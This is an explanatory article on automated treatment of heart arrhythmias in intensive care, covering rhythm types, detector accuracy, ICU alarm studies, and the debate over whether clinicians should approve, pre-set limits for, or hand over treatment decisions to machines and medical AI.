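# Automatic treatment of abnormal heart rhythms in intensive care, and the case for keeping clinicians in the loop

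## Abnormal heart rhythms in intensive care and the steps from signal to treatment

An arrhythmia is an abnormal heart rhythm, which may be too fast, too slow or disorganised. Arrhythmias in intensive care units (ICUs) range from those that hardly trouble the patient to those that stop the circulation within seconds. A monitor at each ICU bed tracks the heart rhythm continuously and sounds an alarm when it changes. In most units, a nurse or doctor then decides what to do.

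Some devices also treat the patient without waiting for anyone's approval. The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerous rhythms from inside the body and automatically shocks the heart. The automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator (AECD) can do the same from the bedside, through pads that staff attach in advance. Engineers have also built systems that adjust a drug infusion. These are all closed-loop systems, which measure the patient, compute a treatment, deliver it and measure again without a person approving each step. How much of the loop a hospital should automate depends a good deal on the rhythm and on what its treatment requires.

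### What the monitor records

A normal heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse spreads across both atria, passes through a relay called the atrioventricular (AV) node, and runs down fast-conducting fibres into the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages that this activity produces at the skin. A small bump, the P wave, marks the atria activating. The tall spike after it, the QRS complex, marks the ventricles activating, and the rounded T wave that follows marks their recovery. Each "lead" of an ECG is a view of the heart from one angle, and a full diagnostic ECG has twelve. The bedside monitors studied at a San Francisco hospital in *Ventricular tachycardia and in-hospital mortality in the intensive care unit* (Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues, 2023) produced seven leads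 from five electrodes.

The width of the QRS complex is an important clue to where a heartbeat began. An impulse that arrives by the normal conducting fibres activates the ventricles quickly and produces a narrow complex. One that begins in the ventricles spreads slowly through ordinary muscle and produces a wide complex, of 0.12 seconds or more. Wide complexes don't prove a ventricular arrhythmia, though, because a patient with a damaged conducting branch or a pacemaker may have them on every beat. The ECG also records only electrical activity, so it can show an organised rhythm in a patient with no pulse, and a patient's muscle movements can produce a trace that resembles a lethal arrhythmia.

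### The main rhythms and how common they are

In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the electrical activity of the ventricles is chaotic and blood flow stops. The ECG trace shows irregular waves with no QRS complexes. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that arises in the ventricles and appears as a run of wide complexes. Some patients in VT have no pulse, while others are awake and talking. In polymorphic VT, the complexes change shape from beat to beat, and the rhythm often degenerates into VF.

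Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular rhythm of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The ventricles keep pumping, often too fast, and AF is seldom immediately fatal. Asystole is the absence of electrical activity in the heart, which appears as a flat line on the monitor. Slow rhythms, or bradycardias, include complete AV block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles and the ventricles beat at their own slow rhythm.

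Estimates of how often arrhythmias occur vary with what researchers count as an episode. Annane, Sébille and colleagues (2008), in *Incidence and Prognosis of Sustained Arrhythmias in Critically Ill Patients*, followed 1,341 patients in 26 European general ICUs. They counted a ventricular arrhythmia only if it lasted more than 30 seconds or staff had to end it because the circulation had collapsed. By that definition, 1.3% of patients had VT and 1.0% had VF. Complete AV block occurred in 1.8% and AF in 6.5%. Prasad and colleagues counted any run of six wide beats at more than 100 a minute, and their expert readers confirmed VT in 11.6% of 5,679 ICU admissions, about nine times the proportion in the European study. The two groups of patients differed, but short runs that stopped by themselves probably account for most of the gap.

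Atrial fibrillation (AF) is by far the most common abnormal heart rhythm in intensive care. *Atrial Fibrillation (AFIB) in the ICU* (Wetterslev, Hylander Møller and colleagues, 2023) found it in 15.6% of patients across 44 ICUs in 12 countries. The order differs in specialist heart units. *How to manage various arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* (Kobayashi, 2018) reports that atrioventricular block was the most common arrhythmia among patients admitted to Tokyo's cardiac ICUs because of an arrhythmia, ahead of ventricular tachycardia and AF.

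Some arrhythmias are much more dangerous than others. In the European cohort, 17% of patients without an arrhythmia died in hospital, compared with 29% of those with AF or another arrhythmia from above the ventricles and 73% of those with a ventricular arrhythmia (22 of 30 patients, so the figure is rough). After Annane and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients already were, only ventricular arrhythmias were still associated with a higher risk of death. AF in intensive care therefore seems to be largely a sign of severe illness.

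### Shocks, pacing, drugs and the choice among them

Doctors treat abnormal rhythms mainly with electric shocks, pacing and drugs. A strong shock through the chest can stop a fast or chaotic rhythm and let the normal one resume. In VF, the operator delivers the shock immediately, which is called defibrillation. When the heart still has regular QRS complexes, doctors use synchronised cardioversion, in which the machine times the shock to coincide with a QRS complex because a shock that lands on the T wave can cause VF. Pacing treats rhythms that are too slow with a series of much weaker pulses, each meant to trigger one beat. Drugs can slow the ventricles, restore a normal rhythm or speed up a slow heart.

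Clinicians first check whether the patient has a pulse. A patient without one is in cardiac arrest, and treatment then depends on the rhythm. The American Heart Association's *Part 9* (2025), its guideline on advanced life support for adults, classes VF and pulseless VT as shockable. Patients with asystole, or with an organised rhythm that produces no pulse, are not shocked and need chest compressions, adrenaline and a search for the cause. The association also advises against routine pacing during an arrest. Speed is the priority for shockable rhythms, and the Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult advanced life support guidelines* (2025) set hospitals a target of under three minutes to the shock. Most hospital arrests, however, begin with a non-shockable rhythm. *A critical reappraisal of vasopressin and steroids in in-hospital cardiac arrest* cites American registry studies in which this was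 true of 76 to 82% of patients, so a device that can only shock could not treat the first rhythm in roughly four arrests in five.

If the patient has a pulse, the next step is to check whether they are stable. For fast rhythms, the American Heart Association's *Adult Tachyarrhythmia With a Pulse Algorithm* (2025) lists five signs of instability: low blood pressure, sudden confusion or drowsiness, circulatory shock (too little blood reaching the organs), chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and acute heart failure. If the arrhythmia is causing any of these, the treatment is synchronised cardioversion, with sedation first whenever feasible because the electric shock is painful. However, the association treats polymorphic VT as unstable in every case and calls for an immediate unsynchronised shock, because the machine cannot reliably time a shock to the changing complexes.

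A septic patient may have low blood pressure and a racing heart because of the infection, which a shock to the heart will not cure. Clinicians following the American guideline therefore judge whether the arrhythmia is causing the instability or resulting from it.

When a patient is stable, there is time for a twelve-lead ECG and for drugs. Current guidelines do not fully agree on how to treat stable VT, so anyone programming a machine to treat it would have to choose between them. The American Heart Association reserves cardioversion for patients in whom drugs and simpler measures fail or are unsuitable. Resuscitation Council UK recommends cardioversion for stable patients with VT of uniform shape if they have structural heart disease, or if it is not known whether they do, and allows drugs where sedation would be risky.

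A drug can be dangerous if the rhythm is mislabelled or the patient's medical history is overlooked. Verapamil slows several fast rhythms that start above the ventricles, but in a patient with VT it may cause a profound fall in blood pressure and then cardiac arrest. Doctors usually slow the ventricles in AF with a beta-blocker or a calcium channel blocker, but these drugs can bring on VF if the patient has an extra conducting pathway between the atria and ventricles. Atropine is the usual first drug for a bradycardia that is harming the patient, but Resuscitation Council UK warns against it after a heart transplant, when it can stop the heart's natural pacemaker.

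Clinicians also have to consider the cause. *Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation in adult patients* (Labbé, Aissaoui and colleagues, 2026), written for the French Intensive Care Society, lists dozens of reversible triggers of AF in the ICU. They include disturbed potassium or magnesium, too much or too little fluid, drugs that support blood pressure, and a badly placed central venous catheter, which can be treated by moving the catheter. Low potassium also makes torsades de pointes more likely, a form of polymorphic VT that some antiarrhythmic drugs can make worse, while high potassium can cause AV block.

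Sometimes the rhythm corrects itself. Walker, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective, multi-site, observational study assessing the treatment thresholds*, followed 210 patients with new AF in six Australian ICUs. Of the 56 who received no rhythm drug, 77% returned to a normal rhythm at some point, compared with 84% of those who did receive one. This suggests that waiting is an option, but it doesn't show that the drugs were useless, because the untreated patients had slower heart rates to begin with.

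Finally, the patient may have a standing instruction not to attempt resuscitation, in which case VF should not be shocked. The instruction need not rule out other treatments, and Resuscitation Council UK wants hospitals to record it within a wider emergency treatment plan, partly so that staff do not withhold suitable treatments by mistake. A patient who has declined resuscitation might still want cardioversion for fast AF that leaves them breathless, and the ECG shows neither preference.

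### One run of VT, five steps, three arrangements

Treatment of an arrhythmia breaks down into five steps:

1. **Sense:** electrodes and other sensors pick up signals from the patient.
2. **Classify:** a person or a program puts a name to the rhythm.
3. **Decide:** someone or something chooses a treatment, which may be none.
4. **Deliver:** the patient gets the shock, the pacing or the drug.
5. **Check:** the signals show whether the rhythm and the circulation have recovered.

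A hypothetical 68-year-old woman is in intensive care with pneumonia. She is awake, her potassium was low at the last blood test, and a line in her wrist artery measures her blood pressure at every beat. At 3:10 a.m. she goes into ventricular tachycardia (VT) at 190 beats a minute. Her systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) drops from 115 to 76 mmHg and she becomes confused, but she still has a pulse.

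The first two steps are much the same however the unit is organized. The monitor senses the run of abnormal beats and, if it uses the San Francisco monitors' six-beat rule, can classify the rhythm in about two seconds.

With a *clinician in the loop*, a clinician must approve each treatment before the patient gets it. The monitor only sounds an alarm, so if everyone is busy with another emergency, the patient stays in VT. Otherwise, a nurse comes to the bed, confirms from the arterial line that her blood pressure has fallen, and calls a doctor. The doctor finds her confused, with a systolic pressure under 80, which under the American guideline warrants immediate cardioversion. The team gives a little sedation, cautiously because it can lower her pressure further, and the doctor presses the button to deliver the shock. Afterwards they check her pulse and start replacing potassium.

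A *clinician on the loop* decides earlier, by setting the conditions under which the machine may treat. For example, a doctor on the evening round might allow a synchronised shock for VT above 180 a minute that lasts 20 seconds with a systolic pressure below 80, and only one such shock before a person must take over. When a run of VT meets those conditions, the machine announces that it is charging. It then delivers the shock unless the nurse cancels, so her silence counts as consent. She has the same things to verify as before, but must now do so before the countdown ends.

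In the *fully automatic* arrangement, the machine acts on its settings whether or not anyone is watching. It delivers a shock, checks the rhythm again, and repeats the shock if the VT persists. The patient may be conscious throughout, because a device that only delivers shocks cannot sedate her. It also cannot replace her potassium, so the VT may well return. ICDs work this way in patients who are at home, far from any clinician. In hospital, staff can easily override an ICD that has misclassified the rhythm by placing a magnet over it, which temporarily stops its shocks.

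Suppose instead that the run had stopped by itself after eight seconds. The nurse would have found a normal trace and perhaps sent a blood sample. A machine with a five-second trigger would have shocked the patient unnecessarily. Lengthening the trigger to 30 seconds avoids that, but it leaves a patient in VF without blood flow for those 30 seconds, unless VF has its own rule. Whoever chooses the delay is making a treatment decision months ahead, for patients they have never met. The instruction not to resuscitate raises a similar difficulty, since it takes effect only if someone remembers to switch the device off.

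### How to measure a detector

Much depends on the second step in any arrangement. The table gives invented counts for a VT detector that analysed 1,000 separate stretches of ECG.

| | VT present | No VT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| No alert | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 19 of 20, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of non-events for which it raises no alert, here 931 of 980, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are real events, here only 19 of 68, or 28%. The other 49 alerts are *false alarms*, meaning that no event occurred.

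A *non-actionable alarm* is a true or false alarm that requires no change in care. If 12 of the 19 genuine runs were brief and harmless, then 61 of the 68 alerts were non-actionable, and staff who get many such alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all. With a clinician in the loop, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary walk to the bedside, but if the same detector triggered shocks with no further safeguard, each of the 49 false alarms would cause an unnecessary shock.

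Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is, which sensitivity and specificity alone do not reflect. If the same detector were used in a unit where VT was present in 2 stretches out of 1,000 instead of 20, only about one alert in 27 would be real.

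## Who should decide on treatment: the main views

People who agree about how a detector works can still disagree about who should choose the treatment when it raises an alert. Some want the machine to treat immediately, because waiting for a person delays treatment. Others want a clinician to approve every treatment, because the ECG leaves out much of what matters about the patient and because someone has to answer for the result. A third group prefers a clinician "on the loop", who sets the machine's limits in advance. Few people hold the same view for every rhythm and treatment. Much of the recent argument is about medical AI in general and applies only partly to arrhythmias.

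### The machine should treat, because people are slow

The argument for automatic treatment is clearest for a patient in ventricular fibrillation (VF). Before the patient can be shocked, the monitor has to recognise the rhythm and sound an alarm, and then someone has to notice, come to the bed, read the trace and fetch the defibrillator. Martínez-Rubio, Kanaan and colleagues (2003) listed these delays in *Advances for Treating In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, their report on a European trial of an automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator (AECD), and remarked that they can be long even on monitored wards. On the figures they cite, survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute the shock is delayed. VF also tends to decay within minutes into asystole, which a shock cannot treat. A device attached in advance removes the human steps. The one in the trial took about 14 seconds to recognise the rhythm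 and charge.

Supporters of automatic treatment had a precedent. By then, cardiologists had implanted several thousand ICDs and had deliberately provoked fast VT and VF in the laboratory for two decades. According to the trial report, early interruption in these settings works virtually every time and leaves no brain damage. If a patient with an ICD can have that protection at home, it seems odd to deny it to someone in a hospital bed. But the comparison somewhat overstates the case for the bedside device, because doctors give ICDs to people they already expect to develop VT or VF, and an electrode inside the heart picks up a cleaner signal than pads on the skin.

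Martínez-Rubio and colleagues also suggested that an AECD could protect some patients, such as those who have just had a heart attack or are waiting for a transplant, on wards with fewer nurses. This would leave the coronary care unit to people who need closer attention. They thought rapid automatic treatment "should be a new standard of care". Their trial could not support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group and so could not show that more patients survived. Cardiac Science, which made the device, funded the trial and employed Kanaan as an engineer, and Martínez-Rubio took part in its advisory board meetings.

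A broader proposal comes from control engineering. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Could Provide Moment-by-Moment Nursing for a Hospital’s Sickest Patients* (2018), Behnood Gholami, Wassim Haddad and James Bailey describe an ICU whose equipment adjusts itself. They are concerned more with the limits of staff attention than with speed. One respiratory therapist typically looks after ten or more patients and cannot watch all their ventilators. Doctors set fluids on their rounds, using indirect signs such as blood pressure and urine output, and aim for levels that suit an average patient. A controller could monitor the same signs continuously and keep adjusting the infusion to suit the individual patient.

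Gholami and Haddad, both aerospace engineers, most want to bring closed-loop stability over from aviation. This is a guarantee that any disturbance leads only to small, brief departures from the normal state. A doctor who finds a septic patient very short of fluid may give a large volume at once and overshoot, which a stable controller should avoid. But they concede that engineers understand aircraft much better than anyone understands the body. When they wrote, they had tried their fluid controller on bleeding dogs and still needed more tests before seeking approval for people.

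Gholami, Haddad and Bailey planned to sell an advisory version first, with a clinician adjusting the pump, and to automate fully once the medical community trusted it. In their plan, human approval is a temporary stage, and most doctors who defend human approval would not accept that. Gholami and Haddad founded the company that develops these systems, and Bailey is its chief medical officer. Their list of tasks to automate covers ventilation, fluids, pain relief and sedation, but not arrhythmias. Anyone extending the idea to rhythm drugs would have to show that the heart's response is predictable enough to control.

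The boldest recent version of this view is about cognitive work. In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and a co-author. They expect AI alone to do five tasks better than doctors working with or without AI: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once a machine consistently beats people, they argue, a person in or on the loop to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises the essay as predicting that autonomous AI will reach some clinical workflows by 2030, while physical procedures will still keep clinicians involved.

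The third author is Khosla's son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The same article reports an objection from John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), that many of the studies behind the essay are simulations and that not all of them support its thesis. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay disputes, agrees that human involvement sometimes makes the result worse, but he still thinks doctors are irreplaceable for tasks like breaking bad news. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, yet fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

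The essay is more relevant to drug treatment of arrhythmias than to defibrillation. One of the five tasks, prescribing in line with guidelines, is close to choosing a drug for atrial fibrillation, but shocking a patient in ventricular fibrillation is not among them.

### A clinician should approve, because the ECG is not the patient

The claim that people make a good machine worse is most convincing when both judge the same information, but clinicians at the bedside often have information the machine lacks. A nurse who responds to a VF alarm and finds the patient brushing his teeth knows that the alarm is false. She may also know that he became agitated an hour ago, that his potassium result is due, or that he has refused resuscitation. Even if the machine reads ECGs better than she does, she can improve the decision by overruling it only when she knows something it cannot measure.

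Hospitals have already had one dispute over letting a machine read the heart rhythm. An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses a collapsed patient's rhythm and, in most models, tells the rescuer when to press the shock button, so someone who cannot read an ECG can use it. Stewart (2018), in *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital*, argues that American hospitals adopted AEDs on a false analogy with their use outside hospital, where they brought early defibrillation to places that had never had it. Hospitals already had manual defibrillators, on which the operator reads the rhythm and decides whether to shock. The case for replacing them depended on AEDs being easier to teach and on the assumption, which Stewart considers unproven, that ward nurses could not learn to recognise VF and keep the skill.

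The American Heart Association endorsed hospital AEDs in 2000, although its own task force acknowledged that no direct evidence supported them. A large registry study later linked the devices to lower survival overall, probably because rescuers stop chest compressions while an AED analyses the rhythm. Most patients do not have a shockable rhythm, so the pause cannot benefit them. Stewart also suspects that the defibrillator industry influenced the endorsement, but does not document this.

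Stewart thinks hospitals are too slow to shock patients and that published response times understate the delay. Stewart's most serious charge is that enthusiasm for AEDs has kept hospitals from considering other ways to deliver a rapid shock. The article doesn't set out a detailed alternative, though Stewart's doubts about the training assumption point towards teaching more nurses to use manual defibrillators. A supporter of AECDs could accept nearly all of this, since a device that has been monitoring the rhythm since before the collapse does not need to pause compressions to analyse it for the first shock.

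Cardiologists in Australia drew a similar lesson when the registry study appeared. In MJA InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), Peter Thompson of Sir Charles Gairdner Hospital in Perth said that critical care areas with well-trained staff do not need AEDs, but remote wards and outpatient areas may, because the resuscitation team cannot always reach them quickly. Ben Freedman of Concord Hospital in Sydney wanted staff to use a manual defibrillator first on hospital patients. By Thompson's reasoning, the value of an automatic reading depends on whether someone nearby can read a monitor, and an ICU is the part of a hospital most likely to have such a person.

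### Someone has to answer for the treatment

Medical bodies add an argument that does not depend on how well the machine performs. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August, leaves physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. It states that technology alone cannot provide accountability. A policy the AMA adopted at its annual meeting that year calls AI an assistive tool and rules it out as an autonomous decision-maker. Some members wanted to go further, and a resolution submitted in March (AMA, 2026) asked the AMA to draft model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

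Some people argue that a clinician must make the decision, because someone must be accountable for it. In their view, a treatment that can kill needs someone who can explain it to the family and who will bear the consequences if it was negligent, and software cannot be sued or lose a licence.

The last step is the doubtful one, because a person can be accountable for a treatment without approving it when it is delivered. The cardiologist who programs an ICD is accountable for its settings, even though she may be asleep when it fires. Accountability seems to require that somebody had enough control over the outcome to deserve the blame or credit, and that the patient or family can find out who it was.

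The AMA itself moved some way towards this in October 2026, when it issued a further framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, a nurse with a few seconds to cancel a shock carries little of the blame for a bad one. The doctor who chose the trigger and the company that wrote the detector carry more.

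Later that month the association explained in more detail how different parties should share responsibility, as Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. In November it resolved to seek laws making the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. So the AMA wants physicians to keep the authority without carrying all the liability. It also has an interest in the matter, since it represents the physicians whose role is in question.

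Supporters of automation have not solved the problem of responsibility either. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI systems, like doctors, will inevitably make mistakes, and that someone has to settle who is responsible for those mistakes before the systems are widely used.

### Clinicians should set the limits

The third view comes from the same October framework. Its central principle is that an AI system's clinical authority should be "earned through evidence", and may grow or shrink as the evidence, the risk or the technology changes. Kallur lists the questions providers should ask under the framework: what clinical function the system performs, what evidence shows that it can do so, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under which conditions, and who is responsible. The guidance is voluntary. It is hard to reconcile with the policy against autonomous decision-makers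 that the same association had adopted a few months earlier, unless the clinician who sets the conditions counts as the one who decides.

Insulin dosing offers a working example in UpDoc, a program that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In the arrangement described in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for changing the dose, and the safety protocols for glucose that is too low or too high. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, by text or through a connected meter, and the program works out the next instruction within the clinician's settings.

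UpDoc uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to talk with patients. Its dosing is deterministic, so the same inputs and settings always produce the same dose. According to a law firm cited by Digital Health Insights, keeping the conversation separate from the part that makes the clinical decision seems to have made validation easier. The company (UpDoc, 2026) advertises the product as a way for clinicians to send out AI agents that complete tasks autonomously on their behalf, and as support for doctors rather than a replacement.

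The FDA's clearance of UpDoc provides little evidence about whether patients do better. The agency judged it equivalent to an insulin program already on the market, based on software documentation and usability tests, and the FDA summary lists clinical studies as not applicable. The clearance also lets the company make certain later changes under a plan agreed in advance, including to the maximum dose that a clinician can configure, so the manufacturer decides how high a doctor can set the limit.

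UpDoc also differs from automatic treatment in intensive care because it only gives instructions. The patient injects the insulin, and can hesitate or call the clinic if a dose looks wrong. A sedated patient on an automatic drug infusion cannot do either, and a drug given into a vein to slow the heart can lower blood pressure within minutes. UpDoc shows that a regulator will accept a doctor's settings in place of a doctor's approval of each dose, but it is a less demanding test of that idea than intensive care would be.

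Some insulin programs go further than UpDoc. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announces an app that recommends doses directly to patients, without a clinician configuring the initial insulin settings or approving each change. By clearing it, the FDA has already gone beyond the third view for this one treatment.

This view is attractive for arrhythmias because a doctor with time to think writes the rule and the machine carries it out without delay. The AECD in the European trial partly worked this way. Physicians programmed the heart rate that would trigger it and could delay the shock by 10 seconds to 10 minutes. They could also put it in an advisory mode, in which it charged and then prompted someone to press the buttons. The same device could therefore fit any of the three views, depending on how the staff set it up.

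The weakness of letting the machine act within limits set by clinicians is that a limit can refer only to things the machine measures. A doctor can write "systolic pressure below 80" into a rule much more easily than "unless the infection explains it". Narrower limits also mean that the machine has to call a clinician more often, and very narrow ones make the arrangement hard to distinguish from approving each treatment. Gupta favours limited autonomy within clinician-set boundaries, and would start with low-risk administrative work and extend it to clinical tasks only after testing and audit on local patients.

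### When oversight is only nominal

The second and third views both rely on a person to stop a bad treatment, but a growing number of critics doubt that the person can. In a Lancet viewpoint from June 2026, summarised in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human oversight of medical AI as more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. Clinicians are short of time and tend to accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias), so their review becomes a cursory approval. In poorer countries with very large patient loads, a rule that depends on someone always being available may even add to the risk.

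They also give two reasons that have less to do with haste. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single clinician could, and a lone reviewer, though presumed neutral under the rules, may not notice harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once. A nurse who sees a single false alarm cannot tell that a detector fails more often in a particular group, so somebody has to collect the cases.

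Clinicians also have incentives to accept an AI tool's recommendations. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. They object that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also thinks the present system relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation.

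The difficulty is greater in intensive care, because a nurse overseeing an automatic shock has only until the countdown ends to decide, whereas an endocrinologist can take a day to think about a nodule.

These critics and the JAMA essayists make much the same observation about human reviewers but draw opposite conclusions from it. Emanuel and colleagues would remove the reviewer once the machine is good enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability. Neither group argues that having a person sign off on every recommendation is a sufficient safeguard.

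Defenders of oversight can reply that a badly designed check should be improved rather than removed. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a comment by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. The person must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to maintain these conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

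Of the four conditions, time is the one that differs between treatments. A doctor can meet all four when software proposes a slow infusion for AF in a stable patient. VF doesn't allow this, because any pause long enough for a proper assessment itself causes harm, so the checking has to happen beforehand, in the choice of settings and patients. The AMA's November policy addresses a different part of the objection by seeking legal protection for physicians who decline an AI recommendation. That protection would ease the endocrinologist's dilemma, but it would not give her or the ICU nurse more time.

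### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values. Someone who believes that a person must always take a decision that could kill will not change their mind over a survival figure. But much of it depends on four questions that evidence can answer:

1. How accurately do monitors and devices detect dangerous rhythms? Automatic treatment can tolerate far fewer false alarms than an arrangement in which a clinician checks first.
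2. How much is speed worth? Saving a minute in VF could decide whether the patient lives, but the gain may be small in a unit where a nurse is already at the bedside, and smaller still for a stable patient in AF.
3. Is the rhythm enough to choose the treatment? If it is, a machine that reads the ECG well has most of what it needs. If the choice depends on the cause, the blood results or the patient's wishes, a machine limited to the ECG will sometimes give the wrong treatment for a rhythm it has named correctly.
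4. Do clinicians catch the machine's errors? If they usually do, approval is worth some delay. If they seldom do, it costs time and protects hardly anyone, and a clinician watching over preset limits is not much of a safeguard either.

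## How reliably monitors tell a dangerous rhythm from noise

Manufacturers design ICU monitors to sound an alarm on fairly weak evidence because missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending a nurse to a patient who is fine. As a result, most arrhythmia alarms are false. A large count at a San Francisco hospital in 2013 found that nearly nine in ten were. A machine that treated patients on the same evidence would need to make far fewer mistakes, so it matters what causes the false alarms and how many of them better software can prevent.

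### From voltage to alarm

The monitor first filters the signal, because electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's voltage along with interference from the mains supply, a slow drift as the patient breathes, and the electrical activity of other muscles. In *VTaC*, a study of ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms, Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2023) took a typical approach. They damped frequencies below 1 Hz and above 30 Hz, then removed the mains frequency. Filtering like this doesn't remove the noise caused by movement, and a moving arm can produce waves that look almost the same as abnormal heartbeats. In *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, Clifford, Long and colleagues (2008) warn that noise reduction often distorts the signal. They add that activity raises both heart rate and noise, which makes the two hard to separate.

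Next, the software searches for QRS complexes, the spikes that mark the ventricles activating. A typical detector looks for a steep slope or a burst of energy, and counts one as a beat if it is large enough and comes at a plausible time after the last beat. If the size threshold is too low, the monitor may count the small P waves of the atria as heartbeats after the ventricles have stopped, but if the threshold is too high, the monitor misses real beats.

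The software calculates the heart rate from the intervals between beats. It also examines the width and shape of each QRS complex, and labels wide, unusual ones as ventricular. It then applies rules about rate and duration, such as labelling a rhythm VT after six ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or more. Ventricular fibrillation (VF) has no QRS complexes to count, so the software looks for coarse, continuous waves instead.

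When the rhythm meets a rule, the monitor raises an alarm. The American standard requires this within 10 seconds of the event. Hospitals choose how prominent most alarms are, from a line of text on the screen to beeps that continue until someone silences them. If the signal stays too noisy for long, the monitor sounds a separate warning and stops analysing the rhythm, so it cannot detect even VF until someone fixes the problem.

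### One month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 patients treated in the 77 adult ICU beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for arrhythmias, 612,927 for vital signs outside their limits, and 791,632 for technical problems such as a failed lead. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, a reported 187 per bed per day.

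Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six types, using seven ECG leads, any pulse or blood-pressure signals, and the medical record. They counted a ventricular fibrillation alarm as true only if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same time or there was a record of a cardiac arrest at that moment. Pairs of nurses agreed on 95% of a random sample of 300 alarms, and the nurses failed to reach a judgment on only 15 alarms in the whole set.

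| Alarm | Monitor's rule | Alarms | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves, no QRS complexes | 158 | 107 | 51 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No QRS for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 6 or more ventricular beats at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 502 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No QRS for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
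| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 6 or more ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 224 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 3 or more ventricular beats at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 40 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 1,405 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

The last column is the share of alarms that were false, or 100% minus the positive predictive value, though Drew and colleagues call it the false positive rate. This share doesn't directly measure specificity. They judged only alarms, so their study can't show how many arrhythmias the monitors missed.

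VF alarms were by far the most reliable. There were 51 false ones in about 2,000 patient-days of monitoring, or one every 39 patient-days. That rate is tolerable for an alarm, but a device that shocked the patient each time would have delivered 51 unnecessary shocks in a month. False VT alarms were far more common, at one to two per patient per day.

Even a correct VT alarm seldom called for treatment. One patient, whose implanted defibrillator (ICD) ended each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of the 502 true VT alarms. Of the other 168, only 25 were for episodes lasting ten seconds or more, and only 12 were for episodes lasting at least 30 seconds. Those 12 episodes, all life-threatening, occurred in six patients. Three of the six had do-not-resuscitate orders, so a device that went by the rhythm alone would have been wrong to treat them, even though it had identified the rhythm correctly.

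### Why so many alarms were false

A single patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%, but that patient alone doesn't explain the high rate of false alarms. Even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

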